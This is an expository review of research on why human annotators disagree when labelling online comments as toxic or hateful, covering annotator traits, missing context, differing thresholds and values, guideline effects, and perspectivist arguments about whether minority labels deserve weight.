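Many studies of annotators' traits understate their uncertainty because they treat labels from the same person as independent evidence. Suppose a dataset has only five annotators over 60, three of whom happen to be strict, and each has labelled 200 comments. A simple regression on their 1,000 labels would give a small margin of error for the effect of age, although the evidence comes from only five people. The choice of comments can also mislead if one group happened to receive the nastier ones.

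Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, avoid this by estimating a separate baseline for every annotator and every comment, then testing whether traits predict anything beyond those baselines. They analyse four datasets of harmful language, including D3CODE and the survey by Kumar and colleagues, and consider up to 19 annotator traits, more than 300 text features, and combinations of these.

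No trait had a clear effect of its own in two of the datasets, one containing ratings of Reddit comments by 262 annotators and the other hate speech labels by 1,385. The Reddit dataset's creators had reported effects of demographic traits, using a model with a baseline for each comment but none for each annotator. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the missing annotator baselines may explain the difference in results.

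The effects they did find often combined a trait with something else. In the Reddit data, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In the hate speech data, age made the most difference at either end of the political scale, where older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives and older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Averaging over all older people would hide both patterns.

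D3CODE split its annotators randomly into two equal groups and analysed each separately. How much annotators valued caring for others was the only trait that predicted ratings on its own in both groups. Being from Egypt or China mattered in combination with other traits, such as social status. About half of the effects appeared in both groups, so the rest might disappear with new annotators, even if they had the same mix of traits.

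An apparent link between annotators' identity and their ratings can also be accidental. In the hate speech data, Hindu annotators seemed to give low ratings to posts full of slang and misspellings, but the researchers concluded that these annotators had happened to receive more of these posts.

These results do not refute the odds ratios from the large survey. The method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it can easily miss a modest real effect. The reanalysis of the survey also covered only about a sixth of the data, and the two effects that appeared in every part of it were whether the participant was happy to see the comment and whether they wanted it removed. These are answers by the same person about the same comment. If LGBTQ+ participants find a comment more toxic, they will probably also be more likely to want it removed, and a model that already includes the removal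 answer will show little additional effect of LGBTQ+ identity.

### How much traits explain

A trait's share of the overall variation in judgements depends on how many people have it, as well as on its odds ratio. About 16% of the survey's participants were LGBTQ+, and given the rates of 40% and 29%, this trait accounts for less than 1% of the variation in individual verdicts. The importance of religion accounts for a little over 1%. Adding the other traits in the table that had a significant effect, apart from education, brings the total to about 4%, assuming the traits occur independently. The rest comes from the comments themselves, random error, and differences between people that these traits don't capture.

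Among African American, LGBTQ and control annotators, people from the same group disagreed about toxicity almost as often as people from different groups. Dutta and colleagues calculated agreement (alpha) of 0.20 among the African American annotators, 0.24 in the control group and 0.27 among the LGBTQ annotators. A comparable measure for pairs of annotators from different groups gave 0.18 to 0.21. On average, two people from the same group disagreed about 76% as often as chance would predict, and two people from different groups about 81% as often. The rate of disagreement within groups was therefore roughly 94% of the rate between groups.

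Some of the disagreement within groups is random error, so identity accounts for more than 6% of the stable differences in annotators' judgements. If random error made up half of all the disagreement, for example, the figure would be about 12%.

Annotators' traits explain much more of their disagreement when they relate directly to a comment's subject, and those traits need not be demographic. In a study by Sap and colleagues, annotators rated how offensive they found five anti-Black posts. How strongly they held racist beliefs accounted for 26% of the differences in their ratings, while whether they were Black or white accounted for about 1%.

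## Ambiguity, missing context, different thresholds and different values

Annotators can disagree consistently about a comment without disagreeing about right and wrong. For example, one annotator may read "Go back where you came from" as a threat and another as a joke, so they are judging different messages. Or neither may know that the writer was teasing a friend from a rival forum, which would settle the matter. They may agree that the comment is a hostile remark to an immigrant but differ over how hostile a remark must be to count as toxic. Or one may see nothing wrong with telling immigrants to leave, in which case they do disagree about right and wrong.

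Any of these causes can lead an annotator to give the same answer twice, so asking the same people again can't separate them, and each needs its own test.

| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The text has two readings | Ask annotators what the comment means, and check whether those who read it alike also label it alike |
| A fact is missing | Give the fact to a random half of the annotators, and check whether their labels change and agree more |
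| Thresholds differ | Check whether annotators rank comments in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line |
| Values differ | Check whether annotators who understand the comments alike rank them in different orders |

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) sorts the causes differently, by whether they come from the annotators, the comments, the instructions or chance. It counts missing context as a fault of the instructions, since the task's designers decide what annotators see. It also separates disagreement that shrinks when annotators get more information, expertise or time from disagreement that doesn't. Disagreement caused by missing facts is of the first kind, and disagreement caused by different thresholds or values is mostly of the second.

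Many of the categories overlap. For example, a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it can divide annotators because they can't see the original insult, or because the instructions don't cover quotations. The tests are therefore more useful for finding what drives disagreement across a set of comments than for explaining a single split vote.

### Two readings of the same words

For *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues had five Americans label each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. The annotators split three to two on 28% of the tweets. The researchers had deliberately included many tweets on which automatic classifiers disagreed, so the share would be lower for ordinary tweets.

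The researchers found many rhetorical questions among the tweets that had split the annotators evenly, such as "What is it with these kids of leftist politicians?" This could be a sincere question about a news story or an insult to a whole group. The researchers concluded that the annotators had disagreed because they interpreted the tweets differently, not because they were careless, but did not ask the annotators how they had understood each tweet.

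For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had annotators read Reddit comments with the surrounding thread and write down the main toxic implication of each comment that had one. The annotators also answered questions about that implication, such as whom it concerned and whether it was positive or negative. The three English annotators later reviewed 47 comments, corrected their mistakes and sorted the remaining disagreements by cause.

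| Answers about the implication as a whole | Comments |
|---|---|
| Identical from the start | 2 |
| Differed only through error | 3 |
| Differed, but were all correct at once | 15 |
| Differed because of a defensible difference in interpretation | 17 |
| Differed for reasons the annotators could not reduce to any of these | 10 |

In one of the 17 comments, the writer says of Israel, "They just lie and immediately get mocked for it." Two annotators took "they" to mean Israel, and the third took it to mean people who support Israel, including its population. The comment criticises a state on the first reading but insults millions of people on the second. The annotators had seen the thread, so missing context does not easily explain their disagreement.

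Error alone explained the annotators' differing answers on 2% to 21% of the comments, depending on the question. It mattered most when they judged whether the implication was positive, neutral or negative. They had differed on 45% of the comments for that question, and nearly half of those differences disappeared once they corrected their mistakes.

These figures probably understate error, because the annotators were judging their own work and may have been generous in calling an answer defensible. The analysis also covers only comments that all three had already agreed were potentially toxic. It shows that people often read such comments differently, but not how often this changes whether they call a comment toxic.

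### Missing facts about the conversation

Some comments are hard to label without the comment before them. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Great argument!" from a Wikipedia discussion. The comment looks like praise on its own, but it may well be sarcastic, because it answers somebody who had called another editor "inherently stupid".

"Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?" tested the effect of context on 250 random comments from Wikipedia talk pages. Three annotators judged each comment alone, and three others also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The two groups reached different verdicts on 13 comments (5.2%). Nine of these were judged toxic only with context, and four only without it.

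The 5.2% figure may understate how much context matters, because nearly all the comments were harmless with or without it. Only 20 comments were toxic according to at least one group, and the groups disagreed about 13 of those.

But some of the 13 would have changed anyway, because different people judged them. If 60% of annotators would call a comment toxic, two random panels of three reach different verdicts 46% of the time. The experiment had no second group without context, which would have shown how much of the change was due to chance. The split of nine against four is also weak evidence that context makes comments look worse, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely.

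A larger experiment gives better evidence that context increases the number of comments labelled toxic. Annotators labelled 59 of 10,000 comments toxic without context and 151 of another 10,000 with it, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance. Yet agreement did not improve. On 123 texts, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. If missing context had caused much of the disagreement, supplying it should have raised alpha.

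Annotators may not use the context they are given. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that annotators who saw more of the thread tended to ignore the extra context completely. They therefore added a question about whether the previous comment was more or less toxic. This made annotators read the previous comment, but may also have encouraged them to look for toxicity.

Giving classifiers the previous comment did not improve their performance. A follow-up by the same group, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), attributes this to the rarity of comments whose toxicity depends on context. Such comments are too few in an ordinary test set to affect the score.

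*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) used 1,500 comments that Reddit moderators had removed, which were more likely to divide people. "Context" meant the title and image of the post, not earlier comments. With context, the share of toxic votes rose from 33.5% to 37.9%. The paper calls this effect significant but prints a p-value above 0.05, which would mean it was not significant.

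The rise probably does not mean that the comments themselves looked worse. Annotators with context judged whether the whole sample was toxic, including the title and image. When they said yes, they marked the comment itself as toxic only 81.2% of the time, or in about 31% of all their votes. That is slightly less than the 33.5% from annotators who saw the comment alone.

Agreement fell when annotators had the title and image as context, which gave them more to interpret and disagree about. In the 500 comments used to compare men and women, Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, dropped from 0.36 to 0.20. It also fell in the other two batches of 500.

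The context also had opposite effects across political groups. By majority vote, right-leaning annotators called 10.2% of comments toxic without context and 4.8% with it, while left-leaning and centrist annotators called more comments toxic with context. Each group had only three annotators per comment, and different people judged the two versions. But if the pattern is real, the lack of context had concealed a disagreement about values, since the same facts led the groups to opposite conclusions.

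### Missing facts about the writer

Annotators usually don't know who wrote a comment either, which matters for words that are insulting from an outsider but friendly within a group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used a program to estimate from the wording whether each of 1,351 tweets was in African American English. They showed one group of annotators only the tweets, showed a second group the likely dialect as well, and encouraged a third to consider the writer's likely race.

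For each tweet, annotators said whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows how many answered "yes" for tweets in African American English. The remaining answers were "no" or "maybe".

| What annotators were told | Offensive to you | Offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the writer | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
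| To consider the writer's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information about the writer made annotators significantly less likely to think that a tweet could offend anyone. Only the mention of race significantly affected whether they were offended themselves.

The instructions may only have reminded annotators of what they already knew, since they could see the dialect in the tweet, or may have made them anxious not to seem prejudiced, as the paper acknowledges. Three quarters of the annotators were white. The experiment compares average ratings, so it doesn't show whether annotators agreed with one another more once they had thought about the writer.

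Classifiers can turn this missing information into a consistent bias. The same researchers trained one on an existing set of labelled tweets. Among the tweets that annotators had judged inoffensive, it labelled as offensive 46% of those in African American English, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white users.

Sometimes the missing context is background knowledge that the annotator lacks. A phrase that looks harmless to most people can be a familiar code in an extremist forum. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes an experiment built around such posts. It excludes posts that would divide people only because the wording is vague. Annotators are asked to explain each label in at least 50 words and rate how relevant their own experience felt. Their explanations could show whether someone missed the code or recognised it and didn't mind. The researchers expect smaller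 effects on ordinary comments, because they chose posts whose interpretation depends on the annotator's background.

### Different thresholds

"The refugees will live off our money" is a generalisation, and probably an unfair one. Two people can agree on what it means, and that it is worse than a harmless complaint and milder than a call for violence, but still disagree about whether it is hate speech. Their only difference is how bad they think a statement must be to count as hate speech.

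The Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley estimates this line for each annotator. It collected labels from 11,143 annotators for 50,070 comments (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*). The method comes from educational testing, where a Rasch model places the difficulty of questions and the ability of students on one scale. The project's scale runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide, and the model places both comments and annotators on it.

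For a single yes-or-no question, the model is

log(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = comment's intensity − annotator's threshold

where *P* is the probability that the annotator says "toxic". The left side is the logarithm of the odds. If the intensity equals the threshold, the odds are 1 and *P* is 50%.

Suppose a comment has an intensity of 0.5. For a lenient annotator with a threshold of 1.5, the log-odds are −1, which gives a probability of 27%. For a strict annotator with a threshold of −0.5, they are +1, which gives 73%. The table adds a milder and a harsher comment.

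| Comment's intensity | Lenient annotator (threshold 1.5) | Strict annotator (threshold −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 73% |
| 4 | 92% | 99% |

The two annotators nearly always agree about the mild and harsh comments, even though the distance between their thresholds never changes. Under this model, they disagree mostly about comments of middling intensity, even when neither is careless or confused.

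The project's full model uses annotators' graded answers to ten questions about each comment. It subtracts the annotator's threshold and also the difficulty of each question and of each step up the answer scale. Kennedy and colleagues call the threshold "severity", but a *higher* value means that the annotator gives lower ratings, which is the opposite of how severity is usually understood for toxicity.

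An annotator who labels many comments toxic may be strict or may have received an unpleasant batch. To tell these apart, the project gave each annotator 6 comments from a shared reference set and 20 others, and made the batches overlap. The estimates of annotators' strictness had a reliability of 94%, so if the model is right, nearly all the variation in the estimates reflected real differences between annotators.

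People with different thresholds should give different labels, so a low kappa between them is not a sign of poor work. A good annotator is one who applies their own threshold consistently.

However, the model gives each annotator a single threshold, and the researchers identified and removed poor annotators partly by how well they fitted the model. Someone who minds insults to religion much more than insults to immigrants would fit badly, even if they answered every question with care. Removing such people makes differences in threshold seem to explain more of the disagreement than they do.

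### The line between hateful and offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looked for threshold differences in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three annotators each labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". The annotators disagreed about 950 posts in the test set. For 42.6% of these, all three considered the post at least offensive but disagreed about whether it was hate speech.

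The paper presents this as a sign that people place the line between offence and hatred differently. But annotators can disagree over three pairs of labels, so an even spread would put about a third of the disputes at each boundary, or slightly less because some posts received all three labels. The 42.6% share is higher than that, but not dramatically. In the other 57% of disputed posts, at least one annotator labelled the post normal.

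Annotators disagreed on 68% of posts with the majority label "offensive", compared with 51% for "hate speech" and 36% for "normal". Different thresholds would produce this pattern, but so would annotators randomly picking an adjacent label by mistake, because "offensive" sits between "normal" and "hate speech", while each of those has only one adjacent label.

The words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels are more informative. The overlap between two annotators' highlights is the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked. For posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive, the average overlap was 0.586 for annotators who gave different labels and 0.568 for those who gave the same label. The difference is not significant, so the highlights of annotators who disagreed about the label overlapped about as much as those of annotators who agreed.

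This is good evidence that the annotators had not simply overlooked part of the post. Other errors are still possible, since someone can highlight the right words and then click the wrong label. The evidence also doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed because of ambiguity, different thresholds or different values. If a short post contains one slur, everyone will probably highlight it, including people who read it as friendly and people who don't think it matters.

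Muhumuza and colleagues then trained a classifier on the majority labels. Its accuracy was 80% on posts where the annotators had agreed and 58% on disputed posts. Training on soft labels gave almost the same result. A version that learned each annotator's labels separately and averaged its predictions was slightly less accurate on disputed posts (55%), but it was much less confident when it was wrong about posts on the boundary (0.50 against 0.71).

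Much of the drop is unavoidable, because the test counts the majority label as correct even when only two of three annotators chose it. About 30% of the classifier's answers on disputed posts matched a dissenting annotator's label, so many of its "errors" were answers an annotator had also given. The accuracy figures show that majority labels are hard to predict where people disagree, which would be true whatever the cause.

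The researchers acknowledge that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could result from one person misreading the post. The dataset also has no personal information about the annotators, so nobody can check whether those with lower thresholds share a background or belief. The researchers recommend replacing the labels with a graded scale of harm. That would record more detail, but people can disagree about degrees too, as they did on the five-point scale in Kumar and colleagues' survey.

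### Different values

If two annotators differ only in their thresholds, the stricter one should be more likely to object to *every* comment. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a football fan may call an insult to their own team toxic but not an insult to the opposing team, while a fan of the other team does the reverse. Different thresholds alone can't explain this pattern, because each fan is stricter about one of the comments.

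In a more serious case, from the study by Goyal and colleagues, the control annotators and the African American annotators ranked the "not brown enough" joke and the complaint about the killer's race in opposite orders. This doesn't prove a difference in values either, because the test works only when the annotators understand the comments in the same way, and some of the control annotators may have missed the irony.

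In the later survey by Sap and colleagues, annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist but posts in African American English as more racist. A high threshold would have lowered both ratings, so this is some further evidence that thresholds do not explain all disagreement. However, the link with higher ratings for African American English was very weak, so that part of the pattern is uncertain.

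The shape of the vote can also suggest that annotators fall into opposing camps. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "opposition index" for graded ratings:

index = 2 × (smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − middle share)

One of their examples is a post that repeats insulting words while condemning men for using them about their girlfriends. Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, with nobody in between. The index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, close to its maximum of 1. If one person had chosen each extreme and three had chosen the middle, the index would be 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16.

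The annotators presumably all understood that the writer was defending women, but they seem to have disagreed about whether toxicity depends on the words or the purpose behind them. This is a harder case than that of the football fans, because the two sides may agree on how men should treat women and differ only over what makes language offensive. A high index can also come from ambiguity, for example when half the annotators read a remark as a joke and half as a threat. It therefore marks a comment as worth investigating but doesn't show why the annotators disagreed.

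Maurer and colleagues found a further sign in the Kumar data that people use "toxic" differently. The link between rating a comment toxic and wanting it removed was stronger or weaker depending on how important religion was to the annotator. For some people, then, calling a comment toxic may come closer to saying it should be removed.

A threshold can express a value, so the two are not fully separable. Sap and colleagues cite earlier research in which conservatives, white people and men tended to value free speech more, while liberals, women and non-white people tended to see more harm in hate speech. Someone who tolerates nearly everything on principle would have a high threshold in a Rasch model. The model can measure that person's leniency, but not whether it comes from principle or indifference.

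### Do better instructions remove disagreement?

If annotators disagree because the task is vague, a definition should help them agree. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*. They showed 56 people German tweets about refugees, in surveys of 20 tweets each. Twenty-five people saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 used their own judgement. Both groups said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was.

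The definition did not consistently improve agreement. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the two groups and three questions. The researchers had already excluded replies and removed tweets that were hard to understand, so missing context and confusing wording can't explain most of the disagreement. Even six annotators familiar with definitions of hate speech had reached an alpha of only 0.38 when they labelled the full collection.

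The definition did change people's views on bans. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't. The people who saw it also gave the same answer to the hate speech and ban questions 96% of the time. This makes sense because the definition was part of Twitter's rules, so a tweet that met it was already forbidden. Yet when the tweets were ranked by the share of people who called them hate speech, the order was similar in both groups, with a correlation of 0.895.

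Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues got a very different result when they used longer instructions in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
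| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition worked no better than asking for people's own opinions, as Ross and colleagues had also found, so the two studies are compatible. Annotators who read a definition of a sentence or two learn that hate speech attacks people for their ethnicity or religion, but they still have to decide what counts as an attack. Detailed guidelines settle many of those decisions.

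The published figures imply that about 20% of the labels were "hateful" when annotators gave their own opinion and about 17% when they followed the guidelines. The share of hateful labels hardly changed, but with the guidelines annotators agreed much more often on which tweets were hateful. The higher agreement therefore did not come from nearly everyone giving the same answer to every tweet.

The result also suggests that different thresholds and values explain the disagreement better than missing context does, at least for these tweets. All three groups saw the same tweets, and the guidelines could not supply missing facts about the writers. If most of the disagreement had come from missing context, much of it should have remained under the guidelines. But a rule can also hide ambiguity. If it requires annotators to treat every use of a certain word as hateful, they will agree on the label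 even when they disagree about what the writer meant.

The annotators may have reached a kappa of 0.78 without coming to share an opinion, since some may have thought a rule too strict and applied it anyway. Röttger and colleagues call this *prescriptive* annotation, in which people apply a written rule whatever they think of it. *Descriptive* annotation asks for their own judgement. A company that wants to enforce a policy needs prescriptive labels, and a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

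Under prescriptive annotation, disagreement shows that an annotator misapplied the rules or that the rules are unclear, and both are faults to correct. Under descriptive annotation, disagreement may be an error or the information the researcher wanted. The paper argues that most datasets were built without deliberately choosing either approach, so they capture neither a range of opinions nor one consistent standard.

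Jigsaw's one-sentence definition of toxicity is closer to the short definition in these experiments than to the detailed guidelines. If toxicity works like hate speech here, annotators who receive only that sentence will largely apply their own standards, even though their labels will appear to follow a shared one.

Detailed rules don't settle every case either. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them in 2021, and even legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. When annotators still disagree, it helps to know which rule each used, but most projects don't record this. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes storing the relevant guidelines with every label. If two annotators cite different rules for the same comment, the rules may conflict or overlap. If they cite the same rule but reach opposite verdicts, its wording may be unclear, or one annotator may have misapplied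 it.

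## Whether the disagreement is legitimate

Annotators who give the same minority answer every time are not making random mistakes, but they could still be wrong. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides agreed at a kappa of only 0.25. Such low agreement does not show that a tumour has several equally correct grades. If a dissenting toxicity label deserves more respect than a dissenting tumour grade, something about toxicity must justify the difference.

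The argument for giving weight to dissenting labels has four premises:

1. A toxicity label reports how a person receives a comment.
2. Attentive people who understand a comment still receive it differently.
3. A reaction is not mistaken just because few people share it.
4. People affected by a moderation decision have a claim to some weight in it.

If the first three claims are true, a minority label can be an accurate report. If the fourth is also true, a moderator who always follows the majority fails some of the people affected.

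### Does a label report a reaction?

People who favour written rules reject this premise. For them, a label records whether a comment breaks a policy. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends this approach for building moderation systems. Under this approach, an annotator who approves a comment containing a banned slur because it doesn't bother them has made an error, even if they are sincere and consistent.

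An annotator's objection to a policy may be a good reason to change the policy, but it is not evidence that the comment complies. One reply is that somebody chose the policy, and *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes "ground truth" in annotation generally as the product of many choices that often stay invisible. But people chose the speed limit too, and a driver who thinks it is too low can still break it.

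A better reply is that applying a rule takes judgement. Röttger and colleagues accept that gaps in guidelines force annotators to rely on their own views for some comments. Even a clear rule leaves room for those views. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it matched the description, presumably because they thought about what would happen to the wearer. Labels made under a rule may therefore also reflect how annotators feel about enforcing it.

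Labels are therefore reports of annotators' own reactions in some datasets but not in others. Kumar and colleagues asked participants how toxic they "personally" found each comment, so the answers are reports of reactions. Labels made under detailed guidelines are mostly judgements about whether a comment fits the rule. Jigsaw's definition is harder to classify, because the version about "people" leaving a discussion requires annotators to guess how others would react, and they can guess wrong. An annotator who answers "no" because nothing online ever bothers them has misjudged other people, even if they would answer "no" again next month.

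### Do attentive people really receive comments differently?

Much stable disagreement comes from missing context or from differences in strictness, and it is not obvious that either kind deserves any weight. According to Zhang and colleagues, toxicity datasets measure how likely an annotator with limited time and attention is to call a comment toxic, while the datasets' makers want to know how likely an average reader is to do so. On this view, any disagreement that more information would remove is noise.

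When an annotator lacks context, whether it matters depends on whether the text's readers lack it too. In the study of reclaimed slurs by Chance and colleagues, two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet about women who "want a lemonade moment". One took it as a reference to Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* came out in 2016, and the other thought it was nonsense. Readers of the tweet would have differed in the same way, so both labels are some evidence of how it was received. Annotators for Civil Comments, by contrast, saw replies without the comments they answered. Readers of the news site could see the whole thread, so an annotator's misreading may not match any reader's reaction.

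Annotators who differ only in strictness disagree about where a moderator should start removing comments, even if they rank the comments in the same order of toxicity. One could argue that they agree about the comments themselves and differ only in how they use the word "toxic". This is a reasonable description of their labels, but it doesn't help a moderator decide which comments to remove.

The premise that annotators can legitimately disagree therefore still holds, but for fewer comments than the raw votes indicate. Much disagreement remained in the retests after the correction for slips, though some unknown part of it is due to missing context.

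### Can a rare reaction be correct?

If nine people find a curry mild and a tenth finds it too hot, the tenth isn't mistaken. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, thinks many labels are like this, and gives "Is this comment toxic?" as an example of a question that often has no single true answer. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold.

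The curry comparison fails when a reaction depends on a false belief. Suppose a post contains a phrase that extremists use as a code for violence against Jewish people. Eight of ten annotators don't know the code and mark the post harmless. The eight reported their reactions truthfully, but they would presumably change their labels if somebody explained the phrase. A good test for ignorance is whether the annotator would stand by the label after learning the relevant facts.

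The same example supports the premise in another way, because the two annotators with the rare reaction are the ones who understood the post. In the 2024 paper, Fleisig and colleagues warn against confusing two meanings of "bias". The two annotators are biased in the statistical sense, because their labels are far from the average. That doesn't make them prejudiced, and the average itself may reflect prejudice or ignorance.

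Knowledge can also distort a reading. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked medical experts and crowd workers which relations between diseases and treatments a sentence expressed. The experts were far more likely than the crowd workers to mark a relation that the sentence didn't express, because they already knew it was true. A moderator who knows a user's history may likewise read an insult into a comment that doesn't contain one.

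Prejudice is a harder problem than ignorance. An annotator may understand a racist post perfectly, know the facts, and still see nothing wrong with it. The label is then an accurate record of that person's reaction, and no explanation of the post would change it. The premise that rarity doesn't make a reaction mistaken still holds, but a reaction can be wrong for other reasons, such as resting on contempt for the people the post is about. The premise is therefore a good reason to record minority labels, but not yet a reason to act on them.

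Plank's definition has the same problem. She counts differences as errors if they come from things like slips of attention and otherwise wants to preserve "plausible" variation, but somebody still has to decide what is plausible. This is easy for simple images. In an example from Fleisig and Blodgett's paper, an annotator can reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". For toxicity, researchers rarely state where the limits lie, and no label is as obviously wrong as "cat".

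### Who has a claim to weight?

Suppose somebody posts a joke about a named woman in a thread that 500 people read. Most readers find it funny, the woman wants it removed, and the author wants it to stay. The decision affects all of them. If each has an equal vote, the joke stays, and the woman has almost no influence even though she has the most at stake. But if her objection alone decides the outcome, anybody can have any criticism of themselves removed. The principle that affected people have a claim to some weight is true here, but it doesn't tell the moderator whether to remove the joke.

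Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give priority to the judgements of the group that a statement may harm, because its members are the most affected and are likely to have the most relevant experience. Usually the people most affected also have the most relevant experience, but not always. A Jewish reader who has never encountered an antisemitic code is affected by it without recognising it, while a researcher who studies extremist forums recognises it without being its target. A moderator should ask the researcher what a post containing the code means, and ask people like the reader how much it hurts, after explaining the code to them.

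Paid annotators usually did not write the comments they label, were not targeted by them, and would not otherwise have read them. An annotator has no personal claim to influence what happens on a website they never visit, so their dissent matters only as evidence about the people who do have a claim. A site loses nothing by ignoring an annotator's view if none of its users share it, but if 20% of them do, the label represents many people.

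It is also unclear whether being outvoted amounts to being failed. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) describes merging different views into one training signal as a cause of epistemic injustice, which roughly means wronging people as sources of knowledge. This seems right when the same people lose every time or when hardly any of them are among the annotators, but too strong when someone is outvoted on one comment and in the majority on the next. People in free societies often disagree about moral questions and still live under common rules, as the 2024 paper notes, drawing on Edenberg and Wood.

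A site can also give minorities' views weight without giving them a vote on every comment. It can give them a say in writing its rules, a way to appeal, or a filter that each user adjusts. Filters are the least controversial of these, but they mainly help readers. If a woman filters out insults about herself, her colleagues and neighbours still see them.

When annotators report their own reactions, a minority label is accurate information if the annotator understood the comment and would label it the same way again. Deleting such a label makes the dataset worse. But it should influence a decision only if it represents people whose views deserve consideration, and those views then have to be weighed against other people's.

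### Four positions on dissenting labels

*Perspectivism* is the view that datasets should keep annotators' differing labels, because more than one can be right. Aroyo and Welty hold the most radical version, in which truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and most closely related to agreement and consensus. This is an odd basis for defending minorities, since a person who agrees with nobody would then be wrong by definition.

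Basile and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivism, which collects many opinions but may still merge them into one label, from strong perspectivism, which keeps every label through training and testing. One of the weak methods they list uses at least twelve annotators and keeps a comment only if the majority is statistically significant. By the usual 5% standard, a twelve-person panel would need to split at least ten to two, so a comment that split nine to three would be thrown out. The method therefore removes the comments on which a sizeable minority dissented.

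Basile and colleagues see strong perspectivism as a way to give a voice to people with minority views. They also acknowledge that it needs more annotators, doesn't fit standard machine learning methods, and leaves no single answer to test a classifier against. Some labels will differ only because annotators were careless, and Basile and colleagues list separating these from real differences of opinion as an unsolved problem.

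*Priority for targeted groups* avoids treating all opinions alike, but Fleisig, Abebe and Klein acknowledge that opinions vary within groups and that some comments set groups against each other, such as a claim that members of one group attacked members of another. The approach also requires working out whom a comment targets. Their program named exactly the right group or groups for 58 of 100 comments, and at least partly the right ones for 81. Newer language models would probably do better, but the target of a comment like "those people again" would still be hard for anyone to identify.

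Röttger and colleagues give a good reason to prefer *written rules* for moderation, because people can read a rule, challenge it and try to have it changed. They can't do that when the standard is only an average of several thousand annotators' labels. But Röttger and colleagues consider neither rules nor personal judgement better in general, and they warn that rules may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing them.

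Aroyo and Welty object that detailed guidelines produce agreement without improving quality, because annotators have to give answers they don't believe. They cite 2002 guidelines for marking where people are, which told annotators to treat geographical relations as permanent. Annotators therefore had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital when a sentence said she "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Annotators who follow such a rule will agree on an answer that most readers would call false.

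Kennedy and colleagues place comments on a single underlying scale, using a model that corrects for each annotator's strictness. They drew the scale's eight levels from academic work, American law on hate crimes and the policies of large internet companies. Dehumanisation ranks above hostility, for example, and violence ranks above both. The annotators' votes determine where a comment falls on the scale, but not what the scale measures. Kennedy and colleagues also point out that annotators can agree because they share a bias, which correcting for individual strictness would not reveal.

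### Three test cases

The positions differ most clearly when an annotator is sincere, consistent and in the minority. In the first case below, an annotator with racist beliefs sees nothing wrong with a racist post. In the second, two Black friends use the n-word with each other, and annotators disagree about whether this use is toxic. In the third, a devout annotator marks "That was a damn good match" as toxic.

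| | Racist post | Slur among friends | Mild profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong perspectivism | Keeps the "not toxic" label | Keeps the split | Keeps the "toxic" label |
| Priority for targeted groups | Follows Black annotators | Follows Black annotators, who disagree | Gives no answer, as nobody is targeted |
| Written rules | Counts the label as an error if the rules ban racism | Depends on whether the rules allow friendly use | Counts the label as an error unless the rules ban profanity |
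| A single scale | Corrects for leniency or removes the annotator | Gives the comment one score, whoever wrote it | Corrects for strictness |

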